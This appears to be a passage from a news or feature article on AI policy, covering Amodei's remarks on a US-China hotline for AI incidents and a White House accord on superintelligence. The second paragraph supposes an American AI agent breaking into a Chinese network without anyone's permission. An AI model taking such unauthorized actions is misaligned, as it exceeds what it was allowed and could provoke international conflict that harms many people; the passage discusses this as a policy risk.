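The visit did produce some results, and Amodei welcomed the steps the White House had taken to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. He also noted that a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended industry-wide measures similar to embedded evaluators. As recently as mid-September, Leicht had found that Trump was not interested in pacing.

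A hotline could make an accidental conflict less likely. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network without anyone's permission, American officials could explain this before China mistook it for a deliberate attack. A hotline would not itself slow AI development, since each government could report an accident and carry on as before. But if a Chinese company had an incident like the one at OpenAI, its government might become more willing to discuss limits.
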